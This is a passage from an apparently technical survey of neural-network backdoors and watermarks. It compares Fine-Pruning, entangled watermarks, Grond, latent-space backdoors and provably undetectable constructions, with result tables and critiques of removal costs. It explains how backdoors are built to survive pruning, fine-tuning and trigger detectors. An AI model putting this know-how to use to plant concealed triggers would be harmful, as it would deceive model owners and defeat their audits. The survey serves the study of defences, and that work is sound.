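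In the other result, described in a survey by Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues actually removed features. They trained a classifier to recognize professions from short biographies, but gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the 67 autoencoder features that the classifier used in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 unrelated to professions. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random features changed nothing. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised it only from 18.2% to 50.0%. When the researchers retrained the classifier's last layer on the edited activations, accuracy reached 89.0% in Pythia and 92.9% in Gemma, within about three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. The deletion had left the information about professions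 almost intact in both models, and most of the apparent damage came from a last layer still fitted to the deleted features.

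## Neurons that serve both tasks: entangled watermarks and pruning

Researchers can only estimate a model's feature directions, but anyone with the weights can inspect individual neurons and prune them by switching them off. Pruning works well against a backdoor that uses separate neurons from the main task, but it damages the main task if the two share neurons. Attackers and watermark designers have both tried to force this sharing, which protects a behavior well against pruning but much less against retraining.

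### Fine-pruning and idle neurons

An early defense relied on backdoors using different neurons from the main task. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) started from the finding that triggered inputs activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. A network with spare capacity can learn the backdoor in those neurons without disturbing its main task. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger. They run clean inputs through the model, rank the neurons in a late layer by average activation, and delete them, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a chosen limit.

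Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks. One identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person, one misclassified spoken digits when a noise pattern was present, and one misclassified traffic signs with a Post-it note on them. The first deletions changed nothing, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Once 68–82% of the layer's neurons were gone, attack success dropped sharply while accuracy held. After that, accuracy fell too. When the researchers stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

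They then attacked their own defense by training networks to handle clean and triggered inputs with the same small set of neurons, leaving the rest of the layer inactive as decoys. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the layer were inactive on both kinds of input. A defender who prunes such a network deletes the decoys first and can reach the backdoor only by deleting neurons that the main task needs. By the time attack success dropped in the face network, accuracy was already below 23%. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

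For a defender who can only prune, these backdoors are entangled. Fine-tuning on clean data changes the result:

| Network and backdoor | Attack success, no repair | After fine-tuning | After pruning, then fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
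| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

None of these repairs lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The same speech backdoor that cost a pruner more than half of the model's accuracy therefore cost almost nothing to someone who could also fine-tune. (The traffic-sign figures stay higher partly because any misreading counts as a success for that attack.)

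Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient from clean data, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. Shared neurons fire on clean inputs, so fine-tuning changes them and can overwrite the backdoor. If so, moving a backdoor onto shared neurons protects it from pruning but makes it easier to remove by fine-tuning.

The traffic-sign results fit this explanation well, but the speech results don't. Fine-tuning alone left the shared speech backdoor at 52%, slightly higher than the ordinary one, and it disappeared only when pruning came first. That is odd if pruning removed only decoys, which respond to nothing. Perhaps pruning continued after the decoys were gone and weakened the backdoor directly, since a defender can't tell when all the decoys have been removed.

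Liu and colleagues also couldn't rule out a stronger attack, in which the attacker picks weights that clean fine-tuning barely changes. As a defense, they suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because at the extreme fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, but they didn't measure how much noise a defender would need.

### A shared neuron that protects nothing

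Entangled watermarks are designed to make a behavior survive model extraction, which is harsher than fine-tuning. In model extraction, a thief sends inputs to someone else's model and trains a new model on its answers, without ever seeing the original weights. To recognize the copy, the owner needs a secret behavior that passes to it through the original model's answers to ordinary questions.

Jia and colleagues show with a tiny network why sharing a neuron isn't enough. The network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner's watermark is that it must also answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. With $R(z)$ for the ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, this network does both:

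$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the number inside the brackets to the range from 0 to 1, and the answer is 1 if that number is positive. On ordinary inputs, the number is $x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2 + 2) + 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which gives the right rule. When $x_2 = -1$, the second term is zero and the third is $-1$, which cancels the $+1$ and leaves $x_1$. This is positive, so the answer is 1.

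The neuron $R(x_2 + 2)$ is what makes the watermark work, and it's also active on every ordinary input. Yet when a thief trains a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs, the copy computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(0.96\,x_1 + 1.08\,x_2 - 1)$$

for ordinary inputs. This agrees with the true rule on about 97% of them. When $x_2 = -1$, both neurons that read $x_2$ output zero in the copy, so the number inside the brackets is at most $0.96 - 1 = -0.04$. The copy answers 0, and the watermark is gone.

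The thief's data don't determine what the shared neuron does. On ordinary inputs, the contributions of the two neurons that read $x_2$ only have to add up to the right total, and many pairs of neurons meet that condition. Most of those pairs behave differently at $x_2 = -1$, where the thief has no data.

Pruning either $R(x_2 + 2)$ or $R(x_2)$ from the original network, by contrast, ruins its accuracy and leaves the watermark in place. Without $R(x_2 + 2)$, the number inside the brackets is positive for every ordinary input, so the network always answers 1. Without $R(x_2)$, it always answers 0 on ordinary inputs. In both cases the network is right half the time on ordinary inputs and still answers 1 when $x_2 = -1$. A defender who retrained the network instead would remove the watermark and lose about 3 points of accuracy.

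### Training a model to treat two kinds of input alike

A watermark survives copying only if what the copy learns from the thief's ordinary data also produces the watermark. Jia and colleagues add a pattern, such as a small white square, to inputs from one class and train the model to assign them to a different, target class. To help this watermark survive, they also train the model to represent the marked inputs internally like genuine members of the target class.

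They measure the resemblance with the soft nearest neighbor loss. Take a batch of $N$ inputs, half of them watermarked and half from the target class. Let $h_i$ be the activations that input $i$ produces in some layer, and let $g_i$ record which of the two groups it belongs to. Then

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2/T}}.$$

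Each exponential is close to 1 for a near neighbor and close to 0 for a distant one. The denominator sums these weights over all the other inputs, and the numerator sums only those from the same group, so the fraction is the share of input $i$'s neighborhood that belongs to its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, this share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If they mix evenly, the share is about one half and the loss is about 0.69. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the model learns it during training.

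A high value means that the groups are well mixed, so the training objective subtracts the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} - \kappa \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{SNNL}^{(l)}.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The sum runs over the network's $L$ layers, each with its own temperature. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much mixing counts compared with correct answers. With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary watermarking, which served as the baseline. Jia and colleagues alternate between batches of ordinary data, with $\kappa$ set to zero, and batches that contain watermarked inputs.

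The two terms conflict because the model has to represent marked inputs from one class like inputs from another, while still classifying unmarked inputs from both correctly. In the researchers' plots, raising $\kappa$ brought the copies' watermark success close to 100% but significantly reduced their accuracy. Entangling a planted behavior this way makes the model somewhat less useful, and a buyer may notice if it performs badly.

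### What survives copying

The researchers trained models with and without the extra term, copied them, and tested the copies. They measure a watermark's success as the share of inputs the model assigns to the target class, minus the share that models without a watermark assign to that class.

| Data | Watermark success in the copy: baseline / entangled | Accuracy of the original: baseline / entangled |
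| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3% / 65.7% | 99.0% / 98.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 9.0% / 58.1% | 90.5% / 90.3% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% / 41.7% | 98.1% / 97.5% |
| Clothing, ResNet | 5.7% / 24.6% | 91.6% / 88.3% |
| Photos in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 7.8% / 18.7% | 85.8% / 85.4% |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 8.3% / 21.6% | 54.1% / 53.9% |

On average, 38% of entangled watermarks worked in the copies, compared with 6% for the baseline, even though the copies were never trained on a watermarked input. The owner's model lost an average of 0.81 points of accuracy.

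The results are much weaker in the last three rows, all from ResNets, a standard type of deep image network. On CIFAR-10, the entangled watermark worked on only 25.7% of marked inputs even in the original model, and results varied so much between runs that the gap between 18.7% and 7.8% is smaller than one standard deviation.

Jia and colleagues blame the shortcuts in a ResNet, which add each block's input directly to its output. A "1" with a white square in the corner has almost nothing in common with a "9," and the shortcuts carry this difference forward even when the layers they bypass learn to filter it out. Training the model to represent the two similarly made it confuse the classes. For their ResNets, they therefore took the watermarked inputs from unrelated data, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier, which reduced accuracy less. Performance also got worse as the number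 of classes grew.

Even 19% is enough for a watermark, because the owner can repeat the test and needs fewer than 100 queries to show with 95% confidence that the copy isn't independent. That rate would disappoint an attacker who wants a backdoor to work on demand, but a model that misbehaves on about a fifth of triggered inputs still isn't clean.

As the name "entangled" suggests, pruning the watermarks out of the copies also reduced the copies' accuracy. On both datasets tested, deleting the least active neurons brought watermark success below 20% only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points. Fine-pruning worked better for the thief, but watermark success still stayed at around 20% until the copy's accuracy began to fall. The researchers conclude that defenses against backdoors don't work on their watermarks.

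### Where the labels come from

In these tests, the thief pruned the copy and then fine-tuned it on labels supplied by the watermarked original. Jia and colleagues point out that such labels contain information about the watermark even when the inputs are ordinary, so the fine-tuning reinforced the behavior it was supposed to remove. The owner of a backdoored model may not have this problem.

Another of their experiments comes close to a test with independent labels. A thief might add a second entangled watermark to the stolen copy, so that both parties can claim to own it. The researchers fine-pruned such a copy with labels from the original model, which had learned the owner's watermark but not the thief's. This removed the thief's watermark after deleting fewer than 10% of the neurons, and left the owner's in place. Both watermarks used the same method, and the copy went through a single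 repair.

Someone who has a backdoored model and a clean dataset labeled by people is in much the same position as the person removing the thief's watermark. The comparison is imperfect because the thief added the second watermark to an already trained copy, which may have made it shallower. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent resistance to fine-pruning came from the labels rather than from the shared neurons.

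Reversing the entanglement directly works even better if the defender knows what to separate. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who knows the trigger and every setting of the method except the pair of classes involved. The thief guesses a pair, makes watermarked inputs, and trains the copy with a negative $\kappa$, which pushes the two groups apart.

| Data | Watermark success without this step | Wrong pair guessed | Right pair guessed |
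| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 41.6% | 30.1% | 0.1% |
| Clothing | 48.8% | 22.8% | 6.3% |

With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and the researchers argue that training a model for each would cost a thief more than the theft is worth. This protects the watermark only while the pair stays secret. Once the thief knew the classes, representing the inputs similarly no longer did much to preserve the behavior.

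Finding the trigger for an entangled behavior may be the harder step. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers by looking for the smallest change that moves inputs into a given class, scored the ordinary watermark at 8.84, far above its detection threshold of 2, but missed the entangled one, which scored 1.24. The researchers attribute this partly to the watermark affecting only one source class, while Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on all of them.

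The mixing was also far from complete. Using the clothing data, the researchers trained two standard outlier detectors on the activations of the copy's last hidden layer. One flagged 99.9% of watermarked inputs and the other 92.8%. Both also flagged some ordinary inputs, which lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 8.6 points. That is a large loss for a filter, but no detector could have flagged nearly all the watermarked inputs and so few ordinary ones if the network had represented the two groups alike.

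### Independent tests of the entangled watermark

Lukas and colleagues attacked eleven watermarking schemes, including this one, on larger models than Jia and colleagues had used. These models were trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. Lukas and colleagues counted a removal as successful only if the stolen model lost at most 5 points of accuracy.

The entangled watermark was one of the strongest. It survived plain retraining on the original model's answers, which removed most of the others, and on ImageNet it also survived every attack that modified the stolen weights. But it didn't survive transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a public model trained on other images and fine-tunes it on the original's answers. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on ImageNet.

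That 3-point drop was the largest in the study. Removing the other ten watermarks caused drops of up to 2 points on ImageNet, so much of the 3-point drop probably comes from copying such a model at all. The combined attack of transfer learning and label smoothing, which trains the copy on less confident versions of the answers, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. Transfer learning alone took about 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost around $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training the ImageNet model from scratch.

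Lukas and colleagues suspect that the watermark is in low-level features, the simple patterns that a network's first layers detect. A copy trained from scratch has to learn these features from the original's outputs, while a public model already has its own and is less likely to learn new ones. If they are right, an owner who suspects a backdoor of this kind could try the same approach, training a clean public model on the suspect model's outputs for clean inputs. This replaces the network instead of repairing it, and it still needs a lot of data. On ImageNet, successful removal took at least 500,000 images, though the images didn't need labels.

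Two details complicate the comparison. Lukas and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of the watermark, because their hardware limited them to applying the mixing term to one layer. Jia and colleagues did suggest, however, that the last layers might be enough. Lukas and colleagues also noticed that planting a watermark, including this one, sometimes made the model forget a whole class. On ImageNet, losing one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so average accuracy can hide a serious loss for anyone who needs that class.

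*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 against thieves who adapt their copying to the defense. After naive copying, the watermark succeeded 39.9% of the time, twice the original figure, perhaps because the network had no ResNet shortcuts. When the thief used only the model's top answer for each input, without the probabilities, watermark success fell to 8.9%, but the copy's accuracy also fell from 88.7% to 82.8%. When the thief averaged the answers over several altered versions of each image, watermark success fell to 2.1% and the copy still had 87.5% accuracy.

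These results also help explain how a watermark gets into labels for ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues argue that a watermarked model gives slightly more probability to the target class when an ordinary input resembles a watermarked one. A copy that learns this pattern from many inputs can extend it to the watermark itself. Removing the probabilities, or averaging out small variations in them, removes most of the signal. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing watermark, but they used copying attacks from earlier work by others.

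On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the lowest success rate was 1.6%. They estimate that at that rate an owner would need about 151,000 queries to prove the theft, under a stricter limit on false accusations than Jia and colleagues used.

### Pruning-resistant backdoors in image models

Papers on new backdoors often repeat the pruning test and report the trade-off as a strength of the attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the model's owner agrees to unlearn certain training images that had been masking it. Once active, the backdoor kept a high success rate across a wide range of pruning levels on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Pruning clearly reduced attack success only after it had removed many neurons, and by then accuracy had also fallen substantially.

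The paper concludes that fine-pruning can't remove the backdoor without significant damage. But it describes only deleting neurons with low activation on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues had already defeated that part of fine-pruning with backdoors that share neurons with the clean task. Fine-tuning after pruning mostly removed those backdoors, so removing this one may do far less damage than the pruning curve suggests.

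Unlearning the poisoned examples may be much easier. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, designed a backdoor that the attacker can erase afterward by asking the model's owner to unlearn a few of the poisoned images. They report that the attack usually succeeded before the request, and that the backdoor was much weaker or absent after it. Making the backdoor more effective tended to make it harder to erase. Only the attacker knows which images to name, so a defender can't count on this method.

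*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of tools. It tests four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods against twelve existing backdoors and a new one, Grond, in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Fine-pruning did worst among the pruning methods. It left attack success above 70% for seven of the twelve older backdoors while lowering accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the idle-neuron assumption fails even for many attacks not designed to break it.

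The apparent loss of useful capability from removal again depended heavily on the removal method. In the table below, RNP, ANP and CLP are pruning methods, and FST and FT-SAM are fine-tuning methods.

| Backdoor | Before repair: accuracy / attack success | With RNP | With another tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 93.1% / 100% | 84.0% / 13.8% | ANP: 91.6% / 1.1% |
| LC | 94.3% / 100% | 82.7% / 33.6% | CLP: 91.0% / 0.4% |
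| Adap-Blend | 92.7% / 99.7% | 78.6% / 1.6% | FST: 90.9% / 1.2% |
| Grond | 93.4% / 98.0% | 91.8% / 85.2% | FT-SAM: 92.0% / 80.1% |

Removing Adap-Blend lowered accuracy by 14 points with RNP and by less than 2 with FST. For eleven of the twelve older backdoors, the most effective of the nine tools reduced attack success to 1.3% or lower and lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points. For the twelfth, Narcissus, attack success fell only to 24%. A real defender would do somewhat worse, because picking the most effective tool requires measuring attack success, which requires the trigger.

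Pruning methods can also improve. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns which parameters matter to the main task and to the backdoor, instead of ranking neurons by how idle they are. It searches for a set of deletions that removes the backdoor from the pruned network, while the deleted part by itself still produces it. The second requirement helps the method approximate triggers using only clean data. The paper reports better results than earlier pruning methods and results competitive with the best fine-tuning, without impairing clean accuracy. This suggests that some of the damage in earlier pruning tests came from crude choices of what to prune.

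Xu, Liu and colleagues compared each neuron's output with and without the trigger, and found that ordinary backdoors leave a few neurons that react far more strongly than the rest. Most repair methods find and weaken these neurons. The Grond attack repeatedly evens them out during training, which spreads the backdoor thinly across the network and makes it harder to remove. None of the nine tools brought Grond's attack success on CIFAR-10 below 76% at any of the three amounts of poisoned data. Adding the same step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove too.

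These figures don't establish strong entanglement, even though the backdoor is spread over every neuron. The four pruning methods missed the backdoor, but they also lowered the Grond models' accuracy by only about 1 point on average. To measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor, someone would have to keep pruning until it failed, as Liu and colleagues did, or unlearn it with the real trigger, which none of the nine tools had.

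Grond may also survive for a reason other than spreading. Its trigger is a faint pattern computed from a clean model to push images toward the target class, so it uses features that an ordinary classifier already uses to recognize that class. A defender who deleted everything that responds to the trigger could lose some of those features, regardless of how many neurons carried the backdoor.

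## Backdoors placed on directions the classifier needs

A classifier that can tell two classes apart must represent the difference somewhere, usually along a feature direction in one of its last layers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors by strengthening such directions instead of adding new ones. Deleting the direction would remove the backdoor but also make the classifier worse at separating the two classes, so they expect these backdoors to be much harder to remove. The experiments support this less than the paper suggests, partly because a defender may only need to weaken the direction instead of deleting it.

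### Strengthening a direction the model already has

In a model that classifies white blood cells, images of basophils and eosinophils produce activations in different regions, and moving a basophil's activations far enough toward the eosinophil region changes the model's answer. The attacker makes the output more sensitive to movement in that direction, then computes a faint pattern that causes this movement when added to an image. Without the pattern, most basophils stay far enough from the boundary that the model still classifies them correctly.

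Only the weights of the output layer differ from those of the clean model. The rest of the network is identical.

### The theory of undetectable backdoors

The design imitates a theoretical one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a backdoor as white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing whether a model came from an honest training procedure or from the attacker's version of it. The algorithm receives a complete description of the model, including every weight and the training data.

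One of their proofs covers a very simple network with a single hidden layer. The hidden weights are random numbers that training never changes, and only a threshold on the average hidden output may depend on the data. In the honest version, each neuron's weights come from a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The attacker draws them from

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; I + \theta\, \nu\nu^{\top}),$$

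where $\nu$ is a secret direction of length 1 with few nonzero entries, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the backdoor. Along $\nu$, the weights have variance $1 + \theta$. Along every direction at right angles to it, the variance is still 1.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $\nu$ to an input, which spreads out the values that reach the ReLUs. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ averages $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ after a ReLU, so more spread raises the average output, and the network crosses its threshold.

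Anyone who knows $\nu$ can easily check for the extra variance. A detector without $\nu$ has to search for it, and there are more than $10^{38}$ ways to choose, for example, 22 nonzero entries out of 512. Deciding whether such a direction exists is the sparse PCA problem. Researchers believe this problem has no efficient solution in the relevant range, because such a solution would also solve the planted clique problem. The planted clique problem is to tell a random network of acquaintances, where each pair know each other with probability one half, from one that also contains a small hidden group who all know each other. Nobody has proved that planted clique is hard. Even if it is, the theory only guarantees that a detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the neural network grows, and gives no figure for a particular size.

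### Why the proof doesn't cover trained networks

Training replaces random weights with correlated ones whose distribution nobody can write down, so the proof has no exact clean distribution to compare with. The direction also stops being secret, because Eggen and colleagues derive it from a pair of classes. They accept that a detector could estimate it, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to try.

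Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detecting the backdoor is still impractical, because trained weights already vary strongly along many directions and a strengthened one looks like another learned feature. The conjecture applies only to a customer who can't train clean models for comparison. This restriction is significant because they made their own clean models by fine-tuning public networks for just five passes over the data. Someone with the same data could make several and check whether the suspect model relies unusually heavily on one direction.

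*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a newer proof that covers some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that greatly compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can then identify a backdoored network only slightly better than by guessing. The backdoor also differs in that adding the secret pattern to an input leaves the output almost unchanged when it should have changed a lot.

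### Attack success on four image datasets

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. They used two pairs of classes for each combination of model and dataset, making 16 settings, and averaged the results for each setting over ten runs.

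The backdoored models assigned 85–100% of triggered images to the attacker's class, averaging 93%. But the clean models also assigned 53% of the same images to that class on average, and more than half of them in 9 of the 16 settings.

The table gives attack success in eight of the settings. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights, and the noise repair adds random numbers to the weights.

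| Model and classes | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet18, erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet18, ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes → debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Transformer, basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
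| Transformer, lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
| Transformer, car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Transformer, fat → background | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 13 of the 16 settings, attack success stayed above 70% after each of these repairs. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method that also missed the entangled watermark, detected none of the backdoors.

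The attack lowered the Vision Transformers' accuracy by at most 3 points. ResNet18 lost at most 1 point on blood cells, but 3–5 on CIFAR-10, 4–6 on skin lesions and 6–9 on tissue.

### Does removal really ruin the model?

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defense they tried neutralizes the backdoor "without rendering the model unusable." Yet they stopped pruning, clipping and adding noise once accuracy on clean data had fallen by about 5%. The results show that these tools often can't remove the backdoor within that limit, but not how much accuracy the model would lose if the backdoor were removed.

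The limit is also strict compared with the accuracy lost to the attack. Eggen and colleagues describe that loss as minimal, but it reached 9 points in a ResNet18 tissue classifier, where accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. Pruning lowered it further, to 78%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected the model before trying to repair it.

Some of the repairs worked well at restoring the clean model's behavior. For erythroblasts, clipping reduced attack success from 90% to 54%, close to the clean model's 49%, and lowered accuracy from 97% to 96%. For lymphocytes in tissue, it reduced attack success from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% in the clean model, and lowered accuracy from 87% to 84%. In both settings, clipping removed almost nine tenths of the increase in attack success that the backdoor had caused.

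The backdoor that makes the Vision Transformer classify basophils as eosinophils is much better evidence of resistance. The clean model never made this mistake, so the backdoor caused the whole effect. No repair brought attack success below 75%, and clipping and noise didn't reduce it at all.

Eggen and colleagues report that the backdoors also survived five passes of fine-tuning, though they acknowledge that enough fine-tuning always removes them. They had originally trained the models for five passes too, starting from public weights, so an owner with the same data could retrain from those weights and get a clean model with about the same amount of compute. They also suggest that earlier guarantees of persistence carry over approximately to their backdoors. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved persistence for other constructions and left the question open for the random networks that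 inspired this one.

The best evidence that removing the backdoor could reduce accuracy very little comes from an experiment that varied the strength of the attack. In the ResNet18 that classifies blood cells, the weakest setting gave an attack success rate of 24%, close to the clean model's 19%. Making the attack ten times stronger raised the success rate to 97%. Accuracy was 98.2% at both settings and fell to 80.7% only after another tenfold increase.

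The classifier needs the direction but not its extra strength. Projecting the direction out could damage the classifier, as the geometry of overlapping features predicts, while turning it back down to its original strength should do almost no damage. Only the attacker can do this exactly, since a defender has to estimate both the direction and its original strength. Clipping may have worked in some settings because it crudely approximates this reduction.

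### Removing a weakness that predates the attack

The attack on fat tissue raised the error rate on triggered images from 96% to 100%. An owner who wanted it below 5% would have to fix a weakness that the clean model already had. The removal cost $C(0.05)$ might be very high for this model, but it would be about as high for a model that nobody had attacked, because it would mostly measure what it takes to make an ordinary classifier robust.

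A fairer target is the clean model's error rate on the same triggered images, though an owner usually can't measure it. The clean rates above probably understate the clean model's original weakness, because Eggen and colleagues computed each trigger for the backdoored model. Triggers computed for the clean model would probably fool it more often.

Small input changes that fool an ordinary model are called adversarial examples, and anyone with the weights can search for them. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish them from backdoors, which require a secret key and can exist even in a model that would otherwise have no adversarial examples. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this difference as backdoor strength, which compares what the key holder can achieve with the best anyone else can compute efficiently. A value above 1 means the key gives an advantage. For one of the 2022 constructions, a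 network with cosine units, the value is below 1, so an outsider can do better than the key holder.

Nobody has calculated this kind of strength for Eggen and colleagues' backdoors, but the clean models' error rates suggest it would vary widely. Tampering with the model added very little to the attack against fat tissue, but it accounted for almost all of the attack's effect against basophils in the Vision Transformer.

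An owner worried about both problems needs a defense against small changes to the input, whatever their origin. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze one that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, but the noise must be larger than the trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

### A backdoor that avoids the classifier's directions

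Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, took nearly the opposite approach. They also modified only the last layers of image classifiers, but steered the backdoor away from the directions that ordinary inputs use. They then hid it under random noise added to the same weights. In six of their nine settings, the triggers fooled the clean model less than 3% of the time, so nearly all of the backdoor behavior came from the attacker's changes.

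The repair was to fine-tune the modified layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images. SVHN contains photos of house numbers and GTSRB contains traffic signs. ConvNet is a small convolutional network.

| Data and model | Accuracy: clean / backdoored | Attack success: before / after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% / 74.1% | 99.5% / over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% / 78.3% | 93.5% / 40.3% |
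| CIFAR-10, Transformer | 97.5% / 97.3% | 99.6% / over 99% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% / 85.2% | 75.5% / 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% / 85.2% | 80.4% / 3.1% |
| SVHN, Transformer | 96.9% / 95.5% | 95.5% / 63.6% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% / 80.8% | 75.0% / 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% / 87.4% | 60.8% / 21.9% |
| GTSRB, Transformer | 98.0% / 97.6% | 70.8% / 56.2% |

For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the repair removed almost all of the backdoor. Accuracy also rose from 85.2% to 92.9% after the first pass, because fine-tuning repaired damage from the attack. The ConvNet on CIFAR-10 recovered most of its accuracy just as quickly, but its backdoor remained. An owner who checked only accuracy would have thought both repairs had worked.

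The ConvNet's backdoor seems to have survived through persistence, since the attackers had tried to keep it off the directions the classifier needs. But that doesn't explain why the results were so uneven. The backdoor direction overlapped more with ordinary inputs on SVHN, where the backdoor survived, than on GTSRB, where it almost disappeared. Choudhary and colleagues reasonably conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is unreliable, but they tried only one recipe with a few hundred images.

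### The dispute over what counts as a clean model

Choudhary and colleagues claim to prove that a backdoor in a trained network can be undetectable. They compare the backdoored model with the original model plus random noise. They add noise because its distribution is known, which makes telling the two models apart a sparse PCA problem.

Eggen and colleagues object that this noisy reference model isn't naturally occurring, but Choudhary and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to be. The noisy model gives the same answers as the original on 97–99.97% of test images, so a sound detector should classify it as clean. A detector that can't distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one must either miss the backdoor or raise a false alarm on the noisy model.

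The argument is valid, but a buyer might not mind that false alarm. Honest sellers have little reason to add noise to selected weights, so a detector that flagged every model with such noise could still be useful. The proof doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a detector without access to the original weights.

More seriously, the tested backdoors are far stronger than those the theorem describes. The theorem requires $\theta$ to be small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$, where $k$ is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, $d$ is the width of the layer and $t$ is the number of altered weight vectors. For ResNet-18, that expression is about 17, but the paper's figures imply that $\theta$ was between about 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues point out that $\theta/k$ doesn't grow systematically with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a theorem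 about the limit of very wide networks. Because the theorem concerns that limit, it gives little information about the networks they tested.

Their proof also allows the detector access to the original weights. With values of $\theta$ this large, the altered weight vectors in ResNet-18 should typically be more than four times as far from the originals as those in the noisy reference, so the detector could tell the two apart just by measuring that distance.

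Many of these backdoors lower clean accuracy enough to be detected. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3% (standard deviation 0.3 points), while the backdoored versions averaged 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points), so a simple accuracy test would probably distinguish most backdoored models from the references. The three published detectors did much worse. Their average advantage, the difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models flagged, was only 0.12. The Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 is a better example of a hidden backdoor because it lost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

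### What undetectability implies about removal cost

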